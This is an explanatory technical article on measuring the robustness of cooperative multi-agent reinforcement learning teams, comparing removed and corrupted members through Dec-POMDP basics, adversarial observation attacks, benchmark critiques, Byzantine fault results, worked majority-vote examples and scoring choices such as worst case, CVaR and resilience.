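# Measuring and certifying the robustness of cooperative learning teams: losing members versus corrupted members

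## Background: teams that learn together and see only part of the situation

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists warehouse robots, traffic signals and power systems among its applications. Each agent, or team member, has its own policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A member usually sees only part of the situation, which is called partial observability, and must infer the rest from memory, its teammates' behaviour or their messages.

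A team is robust to the extent that it still performs well when some of its members are removed or corrupted. A member is removed when it stops acting or sending messages altogether, as when a robot's battery dies. A member is corrupted when it stays active but a fault or an attacker alters its observations, actions or messages. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) point out in their survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that checking each policy by itself is not enough, because the interaction between policies can also be unreliable and grows more complex with every extra member.

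### The model, term by term

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Two robots move on a 10 × 10 grid with two buttons. The team loses 1 point on each step, except that it gains 5 on a step when a robot touches a button. The game ends when the robots have touched both buttons, or after 20 steps. Each robot observes only its own position, so it sees neither the buttons nor its partner. The starting positions never change, so a robot can learn the way to a button it never sees.

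Amato's definition of the model has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the two-button task |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The agents, n of them | Two robots |
| State s | Everything true of the situation at one moment | The positions of robots and buttons and, strictly, which buttons the robots have already touched |
| Joint action a | One action aᵢ from each member, all at the same time | Up, down, left, right or stay for each robot: 25 combinations |
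| Transition function T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | No randomness |
| Observation oᵢ | What member i sees after the joint action; an observation function O gives the probabilities | Its own cell, always correct |
| Reward R | One number per step for the whole team | −1, or 5 for touching a button |
| Horizon and discount γ | The number of steps, and a factor from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 20 steps; γ can be 1 |

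The team return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose γ is 1 and one robot reaches its button on step 4 and the other on step 6. The team gains 5 on each of those two steps and loses 1 on each of the other four, for a return of 6. If nobody touches the second button, the game runs its full length and the return is 5 − 19 = −14.

No member sees the state, so each member's policy depends on its history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. The policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability that member i takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. A joint policy consists of one policy per member. Each member chooses without consulting the others, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Learning is a search for the joint policy with the highest expected return.

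Some researchers use policies that depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, and the two-button task shows how. A robot cannot see whether its partner is moving, but a robot with memory can count steps. If the partner normally reaches the other button by step 6 and the game is still running on step 10, something has gone wrong, and the robot should go and touch that button itself. Ordinary training never produces this situation, which is probably why the robot that Zhao and colleagues trained without crashes never headed for its crashed partner's button.

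Partial observability also makes good policies much harder to find. Over three steps, a member with two possible observations and two actions can meet 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and a pair of such members has 16,384 joint policies. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion. If every member saw the whole state, the time needed to find the best joint policy would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a Dec-POMDP, it grows essentially doubly exponentially in the worst case (the problem is NEXP-complete). In practice, teams are trained with approximate methods, which don't guarantee that the resulting policies are the best available or that they behave sensibly in situations not covered in training.

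### Training with everything in view, acting on local information

Teams usually learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every member's observations and actions. After training, each member acts only on its own history. In the two-button task, the algorithm can use the positions of both robots and both buttons during training, but a deployed robot observes only one cell. Two algorithms of this type appear often in robustness research.

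QMIX gives each member a recurrent network (a neural network with a memory) that estimates the value of every action from that member's history. A second network mixes the values of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team return. This network is constrained so that a rise in one member's value never lowers the team estimate. Each member can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together the picks form the joint action with the highest estimated team return. Training fits the team estimate to the rewards the team receives. After training, members act without the mixing network.

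MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains the policies directly. Each member's policy gives a probability for every action. A shared critic, which is a network with access to central information, estimates the expected return from the current situation. Training makes actions that turn out better than this estimate more probable, and a clipping rule keeps each change small. The critic is not used after training.

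Both algorithms commonly use one network for all members, with the member's identity number as an extra input. This saves a lot of training, but an attacker who finds a weakness in one member may well have found it in all of them. QMIX's mixing network also learns on the assumption that every member picks its best action. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that its estimate of the team return is therefore inaccurate once a member misbehaves. To measure how much a bad action reduces the team return, a tester has to play the game out and add up the rewards.

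### Altering what a member sees, and choosing what it does

A neural policy takes a list of numbers and outputs a score for each action. Suppose a robot in the two-button task reads its column and row as numbers between 0 and 1, so that column 3 is 0.3. The network also accepts 0.34, although no cell has that coordinate, and at 0.34 the score for "left" may fall below the score for "stay". An input deliberately altered to produce a wrong action is called an adversarial example.

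An attacker with access to the network can compute how to alter an observation o to push the agent towards a chosen action a*. The gradient of that action's score, Q(o, a*), with respect to the observation gives the direction in which to change each number to raise the score. A simple method moves every number by the same small amount ε in that direction: o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ Q(o, a*)). If one step does not change the agent's choice, the attacker can repeat the step until the total alteration reaches the maximum allowed size, called the budget. An attacker without such access can estimate the gradients by querying the policy, or compute the alteration on a copy of the network, though it may not work on the original.

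An attacker has to know which wrong action will hurt the team, and when, as well as how to make an agent choose it. Many wrong actions do no harm, and Lin and colleagues stress that a high rate of wrong actions does not by itself make a team fail.

An adversarial policy, trained to make one controlled member lower the team return, supplies that knowledge. If the teammates' policies no longer change, their reactions are part of the controlled member's environment. Finding the policy π̂ that minimises the expected sum of γᵗrₜ is then a single-agent reinforcement learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed, and standard algorithms can be applied to it. An attacker can then replace the member's actions with those of π̂. Lin and colleagues instead altered the member's observation so that its own unchanged network would pick the action given by π̂. Doing this to one member was enough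 to take a StarCraft team from winning nearly every game to winning none.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that a most harmful adversary exists for any team whose policies are fixed. Their proof does not make this adversary easy to find. A trained adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on how far the team's return can fall, and a better attacker or a longer training run might reduce the return further. The proof also depends on the teammates' policies staying fixed, so it does not directly apply to a team that keeps learning after deployment.

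In the two-button task, as long as the robots cannot block each other, the worst a robot controlled by an adversarial policy can do is not press its button. This harms the team exactly as much as a crash. The robot cannot mislead its partner, because the partner cannot see it. In the environments that researchers use for real tests, team members affect each other more.

### The standard test environments

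The best-known benchmark for such teams is *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). Each member controls one unit in the video game StarCraft II, and the team fights an enemy army controlled by the game's own scripted AI. A member sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot at enemies within 6. It receives each visible unit's distance, relative position, health, shield and type, as well as the last action of each visible teammate. The 14 scenarios range from two units against a single stationary defender to 27 marines against 30. Good play depends on joint tactics such as focus fire, in which several units shoot at one enemy until it dies before moving on to the next.

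The main score is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a loss. The training reward is more detailed. It grows with the damage dealt, adds 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win, and is scaled so that the highest possible return is about 20, according to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024). A member receives no information about teammates who are dead or out of sight, so it cannot tell which of them are dead, and this matters a good deal for removal.

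Level-Based Foraging is a simpler game played on a grid. Members and food items have levels, and a group standing next to an item can collect it only if the group's levels add up to at least the item's (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). Members may see the whole grid or only a small window around themselves. The window is 5 × 5 cells in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and 3 × 3 in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

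The settings of this game largely determine what a removal test can show. In the 2026 version, each item's level equals the sum of the three lowest member levels. Any three of the six members can therefore collect any item, so the team could in principle lose half its members and still clear the board. In the two-member version, every item requires both members. Removing one member reduces the return to zero whatever the other has learned, so a removal test there would measure the task's requirements rather than the team's robustness.

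The particle environments are navigation tasks on a flat plane, known mainly from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). In cooperative navigation, the members have to cover a set of landmarks. The team's reward rises as some member gets close to each landmark, and collisions reduce it. In the speaker–listener task, a listener has to reach the correct one of three coloured landmarks but doesn't know which it is, while a speaker sees the correct colour and sends messages. Papoudakis and colleagues class the speaker–listener task as partially observable and the other particle tasks they use, including cooperative navigation, as fully observable. Results from cooperative navigation are therefore weak evidence about teams that see only part of the situation.

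There is a similar doubt about StarCraft. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose members saw only the step number and their own identity. These blind teams did as well as ordinary ones on several scenarios, and failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14. The original scenarios start the same way every time, so a team can get far by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. Ellis and colleagues argue that partial observability is meaningful only when one member observes something relevant to another's choice that the other doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. Their replacement benchmark randomises the teams and starting positions, and an optional extension hides each enemy from all but the first member to spot it.

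The two-button task would do badly by this standard while both robots are working, since each could replay a fixed list of moves. A robot's limited view matters only once its partner crashes. So the members of a team can score perfectly on a benchmark without having to infer anything about each other, then need to do so for the first time when one of them fails.

More recent audits suggest the problem is widespread. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined teams on 37 scenarios, including particle tasks and a StarCraft-like combat suite, and found that success rarely required members to infer hidden facts from their histories. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that policies without memory sometimes match or beat policies with memory, even on benchmarks designed to require it. These environments can still be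 useful for robustness tests, because a policy may rely on observations it doesn't need, and false observations can then mislead it. But before drawing conclusions about partial observability from a result, a tester would do well to repeat the experiment of Ellis and colleagues on the chosen task by training a team that sees only the current timestep and checking how much return it loses.

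## Why a corrupted member does more harm than a missing one

In the two-button task, a corrupted robot can do no more harm than a crashed one, because its partner neither sees it nor hears from it. Most teams rely more on what each member reports and does, so a member that keeps working incorrectly usually does more harm than one that has stopped. A vote among nine scouts shows how large this difference can get and what causes it, and is simple enough to calculate exactly.

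### Nine scouts and a majority vote

Nine scouts each try to establish the same hidden fact, say whether a bridge will hold, and each reports yes or no. A report is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the team follows the majority. Among n working scouts, the probability that exactly j are right is

P(j) = C(n, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j scouts out of n. The full team needs at least five correct reports. Adding the probabilities for nine, eight, seven, six and five gives

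0.1342 + 0.3020 + 0.3020 + 0.1762 + 0.0661 ≈ 0.980.

Now suppose two scouts break down and send nothing. Four correct reports out of seven are enough, so the team is right with probability

0.2097 + 0.3670 + 0.2753 + 0.1147 ≈ 0.967.

Suppose instead that the two keep reporting, but always the opposite of the truth. The team still counts nine votes and still needs five correct ones, which must all come from the seven working scouts:

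0.2097 + 0.3670 + 0.2753 ≈ 0.852.

The dropped term, 0.1147, is the probability that the seven split four to three in favour of the truth. In every other case the two false votes do not change the outcome. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) likewise observe in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a few traitors in an army can swing a majority vote only when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided.

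If four scouts break down, the team is right when at least three of the remaining five reports are correct, which happens with probability 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 ≈ 0.942. If four scouts report falsely, the other five must all be right, which happens with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, lower than the 0.5 from tossing a coin.

Milder kinds of corruption fall in between:

| What the affected scouts do | Team is right, two affected | Team is right, four affected |
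|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| Report at random | 94.5% | 86.9% |
| Report the opposite of what they observe | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Report the opposite of the truth | 85.2% | 32.8% |

Even random reports do more harm than silence, because they still count as votes. A scout with its sensor wired backwards is wrong only 80% of the time, because it sometimes inverts a mistaken reading into a correct one. The last row assumes an adversary who already knows the answer, so it is a worst case, not a forecast of ordinary faults.

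If the team knew which scouts were reporting falsely, it could discard their reports and return to 96.7% or 94.2%. It could even believe the opposite of what they reported and always be right. An adversary who expected this would switch to random reports, which carry no information, so the adversary could not push a team that knows who is corrupted below the removal figures. In this example, the entire gap between 94.2% and 32.8% therefore comes from not knowing who is corrupted.

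### The ordering, and where it fails

Part of this holds for any team. Let J(K, σ) be the expected team return when the members in a set K follow some rule σ in place of their own policies, while everyone else carries on as trained. Then, for a given number k of affected members:

- worst corruption is the lowest J(K, σ) over all sets of k members and all rules the adversary can use;
- worst removal is the lowest J(K, do nothing) over all sets of k members;
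- average removal is the mean of J(K, do nothing) over the same sets.

If "do nothing" is among the rules the adversary can use, then

worst corruption ≤ worst removal ≤ average removal.

The left-hand inequality holds because the adversary can always imitate the worst crash. The right-hand one holds because the lowest of several numbers cannot exceed their mean. The equivalent step for computer networks is that a protocol that tolerates t arbitrary faults also tolerates t crashes, which *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) calls immediate.

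A tester has only estimates of the true minimum returns. A badly trained adversarial policy may do less damage than a member standing still. If the measured return is higher under corruption than under removal, the most likely explanation is a weak attack.

Losing a member can harm the team more than having one corrupted if the adversary has a small budget. For example, an attacker who can change each number in a member's observation by at most 0.01 might be unable to make that member stop, as a crash would, or do anything equally harmful.

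The argument also requires that doing nothing look the same as a crash to everyone else, which can fail when a removal changes the physical situation. An idle marine in StarCraft still draws enemy fire, but one that the tester has deleted from the map does not. A drone that loses power falls, perhaps onto a teammate, and it may have no normal action with the same effect. The requirement also fails if the system announces crashes to the survivors, because an adversary that merely idles triggers no announcement.

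A faulty member can do more damage than a crashed one even when no adversary controls it. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten small robots that travel towards an infrared beacon as a group. Each robot stays with the swarm by turning towards the infrared flashes of the others. The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them. This would take 328 seconds on average if a failed robot did not slow the swarm. It took 387 seconds with one completely dead robot and 453 with two. It took 879 seconds with one robot whose motors had failed but which kept flashing, and 1,279 with two.

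A stationary robot that keeps flashing still attracts its neighbours and anchors the swarm, whereas a dead robot is only an obstacle. With two flashing robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs, and even in those runs up to three healthy robots stayed behind. One dead robot added 59 seconds, which is well within the variation between runs (the standard deviations were 174 and 132 seconds), but the extra 551 seconds for one flashing robot are hard to attribute to chance. These robots followed hand-written rules, so the result doesn't carry over directly to learned policies, but it does weaken the idea that size alone protects a team. In Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability model, a larger swarm has failures more often and takes longer to get clear of each one, and its reliability is down to one half at 40 robots.

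### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Computer scientists were studying the same contrast long before anyone trained teams by reinforcement learning. A computer with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different false messages to different recipients and colluding with other faulty machines.

The simplest comparison uses several copies of one program running on separate machines. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, shows that t + 1 copies are enough to survive t crashes, since any copy still running gives the right output. Surviving t Byzantine faults takes 2t + 1 copies and a majority vote. The crash result assumes fail-stop failures, in which the other machines can detect that the failed one has stopped.

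By this rule, nine copies survive four Byzantine faults, yet a team of nine scouts that includes four false reporters is right only 32.8% of the time. Healthy copies process the same requests in the same order and always agree on the correct output, whereas healthy scouts observe the world separately and are each wrong one time in five. Their honest mistakes use up some of the margin that would otherwise absorb false votes. A tester therefore can't use a threshold from distributed computing to determine how many corrupted members a learning team can tolerate.

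Agreement gets harder when the machines must first settle what the request was. Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove that with ordinary messages, n generals can cope with m traitors only if n is at least 3m + 1. Their argument for three generals depends on what one participant can observe. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, since loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant honestly passes on "retreat". The first lieutenant has received the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant,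 who heard "retreat" from the commander, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

With a third lieutenant, the generals could settle the matter by majority. Signatures that nobody can forge would also solve the problem, because a traitor could no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. With signed messages, the generals can cope with any number of traitors.

Timing matters as well. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, give the smallest number of machines that can agree despite t faults:

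| Message delays and machine speeds | Crash | Byzantine, signed messages | Byzantine, unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits exist and the machines know them | Any number of faults | Any number of faults | 3t + 1 |
| Limits exist but are unknown, or hold only from some unknown time on | 2t + 1 | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 |
| No limits | Impossible even for one fault | Impossible | Impossible |

In the middle row, nine machines are enough to tolerate four crashes, but four Byzantine faults require 13. If delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one machine may crash, because a stopped machine looks the same as a slow one.

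Tolerating corrupted machines also requires a better-connected network than tolerating crashes. If machines can send messages only to their neighbours, crash tolerance requires that the network stay connected after losing any f machines, according to *Crash-Tolerant Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2014). Byzantine tolerance requires that it stay connected after losing any 2f. With f + 1 separate routes between two machines, at least one route survives f crashes. If f machines may instead alter the messages they pass on, 2f + 1 routes ensure that the true copies of a message outnumber the altered ones.

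All these results depend on assumptions that a learning team may not meet. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that a general can tell when a message is missing. A StarCraft unit doesn't meet the last condition because it can't tell a dead teammate from one out of sight. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a team to run an agreement protocol.

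### How partial observability widens the gap

False reports do harm because members that see only part of the situation have to rely on evidence they can't check. A scout that could see the bridge perfectly for itself would not need the others' reports, so false ones would do no harm.

Suppose ten members want to agree on the average of ten numbers, and each member can see only its own. Nine of the numbers average 5. A corrupted tenth member that wants the team to settle on 20 can report its number as 155, because (45 + 155) / 10 = 20. If any number is possible, nobody can prove that this one is false. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*, give the general theorem that if an algorithm always finds the team's optimum when everyone is honest, then one adversary can steer all the members to any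 value without detection. An algorithm that resists such an adversary must therefore sometimes miss the optimum when nobody is corrupted.

False observations can also disrupt coordination among healthy members. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on StarCraft units that normally focus their fire on the weakest enemy. The attacker alters the units' observations so that they disagree about which enemy is weakest. Each unit then makes a sensible choice given what it sees, but the team spreads its fire. When members' views barely overlap, they are even less likely to notice that they disagree.

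Partial observability also hides failures, although this applies to crashes as well as corruption. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that members trained together come to expect particular behaviour from teammates they can't observe, and that coordination breaks down when a malfunctioning member stops behaving that way. They found robustness hardest to achieve in small teams, where a single failure disrupts more of the coordination.

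Removing a member does more harm when the crash goes unnoticed, which by itself would bring removal closer to corruption. But a crash usually becomes apparent in time, while a corrupted member can continue to seem normal. Suppose the robots in the two-button task could send each other short messages. One robot touches its button on step 4 and its partner crashes. By step 10 the first robot infers from the silence that something is wrong, so it heads for the other button and touches it on step 16. The return is 10 − 14 = −4. If the partner is corrupted instead and sends "on my way" at every step, the first robot may wait until time runs out, for a return of −14. Without messages the two failures were equally bad. With messages corruption is worse, because the channel that helps the team cope with a crash also lets a corrupted robot mislead its partner.

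Even a team that suspects corruption needs time to identify the corrupted members. Suppose two of the nine scouts always report falsely, and the team learns the truth after each round. The odds that a given scout is corrupted start at 2 to 7. A working scout is wrong with probability 0.2 and a corrupted one with probability 1, so each wrong report multiplies those odds by five. The probability that the scout is corrupted rises to 59% after one wrong report, 88% after two, and 97% after three. A more careful adversary would have its scouts report falsely only half the time. Each wrong report would then multiply the odds by only 2.5, and each correct one would multiply them by 0.625. The evidence would take about 22 rounds on average to reach the same level, while an episode of the two-button task lasts only 20 steps.

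Real teams are in a worse position than this, because they seldom learn the truth after each step and don't know how a corrupted member would behave. Li and colleagues have members learn beliefs about who is corrupted, but prove only that these beliefs reach the truth as time goes to infinity. Their guarantee that the ideal policy does at least as well as a more cautious one therefore holds only in the long run, which is little help if the damage comes early.

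Under partial observability, ignoring unusual reports instead of identifying the corrupted member also harms the team. Pirani and colleagues describe a network of two equal groups, in which each member is connected to everyone in its own group and to one counterpart in the other. One group starts with the value 0 and the other with 1. To guard against a single corrupted neighbour, every member discards the most extreme values it receives. The only value that differs from a member's own is its counterpart's, so everyone discards it and the groups never agree, although nobody is corrupted. In a team with partial views, the member with the odd report may be the only one that has seen something new. Some certified defences avoid singling out odd reports by voting over subsets of the messages.

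### How acting on local information can narrow it

Limiting what each member observes can also protect a team. A member that doesn't observe a teammate can't react to that teammate's strange behaviour, so a disturbance has fewer ways to spread. *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* (Zhao, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct case for this, with a theorem and tests on a real robot.

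Suppose every member of a team sees the full state, shares the reward and estimates its actions' advantages in the same way. If a single controller moves all the parts instead, choosing each part's action independently given the state, the gradient that trains it equals the sum of the members' gradients. The difference between the team and the controller matters only when the members see less than the full state. In two simulated tasks, researchers restricted what members could see, for instance to between two and eight of the nearest teammates, and the return hardly changed. Distant information seems to matter little in these tasks, so they can't show how much a limited view lowers the return in tasks where distant information does matter.

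The theorem concerns members on a fixed network. Each member's next state depends on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours, each acts on its own state alone, and the team reward is the average of the members' individual rewards. A disturbance can then travel only one link per step. If it starts more than h links away from member i, nothing changes for member i during the first h steps, and only the discounted rewards after that can differ. With individual rewards between 0 and r̄, member i's expected return can change by at most

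r̄ γʰ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

The theorem covers a one-time difference in the starting state and first actions. The same counting of steps would apply to a distant member that stays corrupted, because the limit already assumes the worst case from the moment the disturbance arrives.

The step from one member to the whole team is less secure, because the proof averages this limit over all members, including the disturbed member and others less than h links away, to whom it doesn't apply. (The theorem also includes an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) that doesn't follow from the proof, but this only loosens the stated limit.) If a fraction m of the team lies within h links, the argument supports a limit of [m + (1 − m)γʰ⁺¹] r̄/(1 − γ). In a small or densely connected team, m is close to 1, so this limit rules out almost nothing.

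The discount factor weakens the theorem's guarantee further. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a member more than five links away could still lose 94% of the largest possible amount. That figure falls to 10% only at a distance of nearly 230 links. The theorem helps explain why local information might keep a disturbance from spreading, but for most teams it does not give a useful bound.

In the robot experiment, a wheeled base carrying an arm had to bring the end of the arm to a target point. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues compared one controller for everything, two members that both saw everything, and two members that each saw only local information. They tested each version on three targets under normal conditions, with the arm disabled, and with the arm disabled and its starting position shifted.

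Under normal conditions, all three versions worked, and the single controller came closest to the targets. With the arm disabled, the members with local information came closest, while the pair with full information drove away from the target in all three trials. With the shifted arm, only the members with local information succeeded consistently. Simulations with ten slightly varied runs per target showed the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that a base that doesn't read the arm's joints never receives the unfamiliar readings of a broken arm.

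Seeing everything can't fully explain the pair's trouble, because the single controller also saw everything and coped with the disabled arm much better. The researchers suspect that the pair needed more training data. The tests also covered only removal and a changed starting position on a team of two, and the arm never worked against the base. They are evidence that local information helps a team survive a loss, but the idea that it also helps against a corrupted teammate remains a reasonable guess.

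### Three gaps that a test can confuse

The gap between removal and corruption compares how much the same number of members can harm the team by stopping and by acting wrongly. With four of the nine scouts affected, the team scores 94.2% if they stop and 32.8% if they act wrongly. A team's score after random crashes doesn't show how large this gap is.

**Random versus worst-chosen members.** The nine scouts are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which ones fail. Suppose instead that four of them can report to the team only through a fifth, the relay, and that the team settles ties by a coin toss. Losing one scout at random leaves the team right 95.9% of the time on average. Losing the relay silences five scouts and leaves the team right 89.6% of the time. A corrupted relay can falsify all five reports, making the team wrong every time.

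Pirani and colleagues illustrate the difference between random faults and attacks with a network of n machines in which one machine joins two halves. A random fault hits that machine with probability 1/n, while an attacker targets it deliberately. Finding the worst set of members to corrupt is hard in a large team. Four members out of 27 can be chosen in 17,550 ways, and *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. The timing of a failure also matters. Mguni and colleagues trained an adversary to decide which vehicle should malfunction, and when, in a simulated traffic task. The adversary concentrated on intersections and on the points where vehicles enter or leave.

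Member-level robustness is how far someone can alter a single member's input before its action changes. Team-level robustness is how much of its return the team keeps when members fail. If a tester proves that no alteration within the budget can change the reports of seven particular scouts out of nine, the team is still right at least 85.2% of the time, because the other two can do no worse than always report falsely. The same proof for only four scouts guarantees nothing, because the other five can outvote them. If all nine scouts share one network, it makes little sense to treat their failures as independent.

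A team can fail while every member works as trained. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one in which each member picks the best action by its own estimates, but the actions don't fit together. They use disagreement between members' predicted returns as a warning sign. If one member expects a return of 100 from a starting state and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong, since both trained on the same reward. In most of the configurations they tried, across four environments, picking starting states with a large disagreement exposed more failures than random or genetic search did. They measure failure by low return, which can result from poor coordination or from one member's poor play. None of these failures involved an attacker, so a tester who sees a low return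 under corruption should replay the same starting states with nobody corrupted before blaming the corruption.

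## Deciding what to test and which score to report

A team can withstand one kind of failure and collapse under another, and the same results can look good or bad depending on how the tester summarizes them. Before testing, the tester has to decide what fails, how many members it affects, how severe it is and whether it stays with the same members. Choosing between an average and a worst-case score matters just as much.

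### Specifying the failure

| What fails | What the tester does | What the budget should state |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Stops a member from acting and sending | How many members stop, from which step, and whether they return |
| Observation | Changes the numbers a member receives | The largest change to each number, and on how many steps |
| Action | Replaces the action a member chose | The probability of replacement on each step |
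| Message | Changes, delays or drops what a member sends | How many senders, and what share of their messages |
| Environment | Changes masses, speeds, obstacles or demand | The range of each quantity |

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for testing several of these together, noting that existing attacks each covered only one aspect. Some tests make others unnecessary, though. False observations can harm the team only through what the deceived member then does or sends, so a team that copes with an adversary fully controlling a member's actions and messages also copes with any false observations that reach that member. This reasoning requires testing against the true worst-case adversary, which a tester rarely has, and it doesn't cover small errors in everyone's observations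 at once.

A budget should have clear units and a reason for its size. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a single agent that manages a power grid. They mostly limited changes in its readings to 10%, because earlier work had found that the grid's own error checks miss changes up to that size. The budget in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) is harder to interpret. The paper describes a StarCraft test that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each enemy's normalised position. If 1 stands for the edge of a unit's view, as is usual in this benchmark, the typical error is nearly 7 units of distance, which is more than the shooting range.

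The tester also has to decide whether the affected members change during an episode. A broken sensor usually stays broken, but an attacker on the radio network might switch targets at every step. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) describes an attack of this second type, in which a trained function reads the current state and divides the alteration among the members. "One corrupted member" can therefore mean one member per episode or one at a time, and an attacker limited to one at a time may still reach the whole team before the episode ends. The two cases also call for different defences. If the same two of the nine scouts always report falsely, each mistake adds to the evidence against them, but if the false reporters change at random every round, a scout's record doesn't help predict whether its next report is false.

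The adversary that Mguni and colleagues trained can choose a new member at every step, but it is penalized for each malfunction. With a penalty near zero it can benefit from attacking all the time, and with a high penalty it attacks only where the harm is greatest. This is convenient for training, but a fixed number of malfunctions (which they also tried) seems fairer for comparing teams, since an adversary penalized per malfunction may attack one team more often than another.

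### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a tester runs two teams on the two-button task under 100 equally likely faults. The first team gets a return of 6 under 98 of them and −14 under the other two. The second gets 5 every time. The first team has the better average, 5.6 against 5, and is the better choice if faults occur at random. If an attacker can choose the fault, the second team is the better choice, because the attacker will pick one of the two faults that give the first team −14.

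*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines two scores that lie between these extremes. The value at risk at 5% is the return at the fifth percentile. For the first team this is still 6, because only two of its hundred results are bad. The conditional value at risk at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of returns. For the first team these are two returns of −14 and three of 6, which average −2. This score also equals the lowest average return an adversary can cause by making any fault up to 20 times as likely. Raising the percentage to 100% gives the ordinary average, and lowering it toward zero gives the worst case.

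A worst-case score should be the lowest *expected* return over the faults, but luck can easily distort it. If a tester runs 50 equally harmful faults once each and the returns follow a bell curve, the lowest return will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations below the true mean. The tester can avoid this by averaging many episodes per fault, rerunning the worst fault with new random seeds, and reporting the average return from the rerun.

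The measured worst case also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for it. The grid agent of Tjhay and colleagues kept more than 90% of its normal reward in most settings under random errors and a gradient-based attack, but less than 30% under an attack learned by reinforcement learning. A tester who ran only the first two tests would have called the agent robust. But the learned attack could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which the gradient attack's 10% limit ruled out, so the larger changes may explain part of the drop.

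### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate robustness, which is performance during a disturbance, from resilience, which is recovery afterwards. For a joint policy π and a disturbance u from some set, their definitions amount to

robustness(π) = E over u and s₀ of [Σ γᵗrₜ, starting from s₀, with u acting throughout]

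resilience(π) = E over u and sᵤ of [Σ γᵗrₜ, starting from sᵤ, with no further disturbance]

where E is the expected value, s₀ is an ordinary starting state and sᵤ is a state the team ended up in under the disturbance.

In the two-button task, suppose one robot's motors jam for the whole episode and its partner doesn't react. The return, −14, is the robustness score. To score resilience, the tester takes the state after, say, eight steps, frees the motors and starts counting again. The freed robot needs six steps to reach its button, so the return is 5 − 5 = 0. An undisturbed robot would earn the same from that state, so recovery is complete although robustness was poor.

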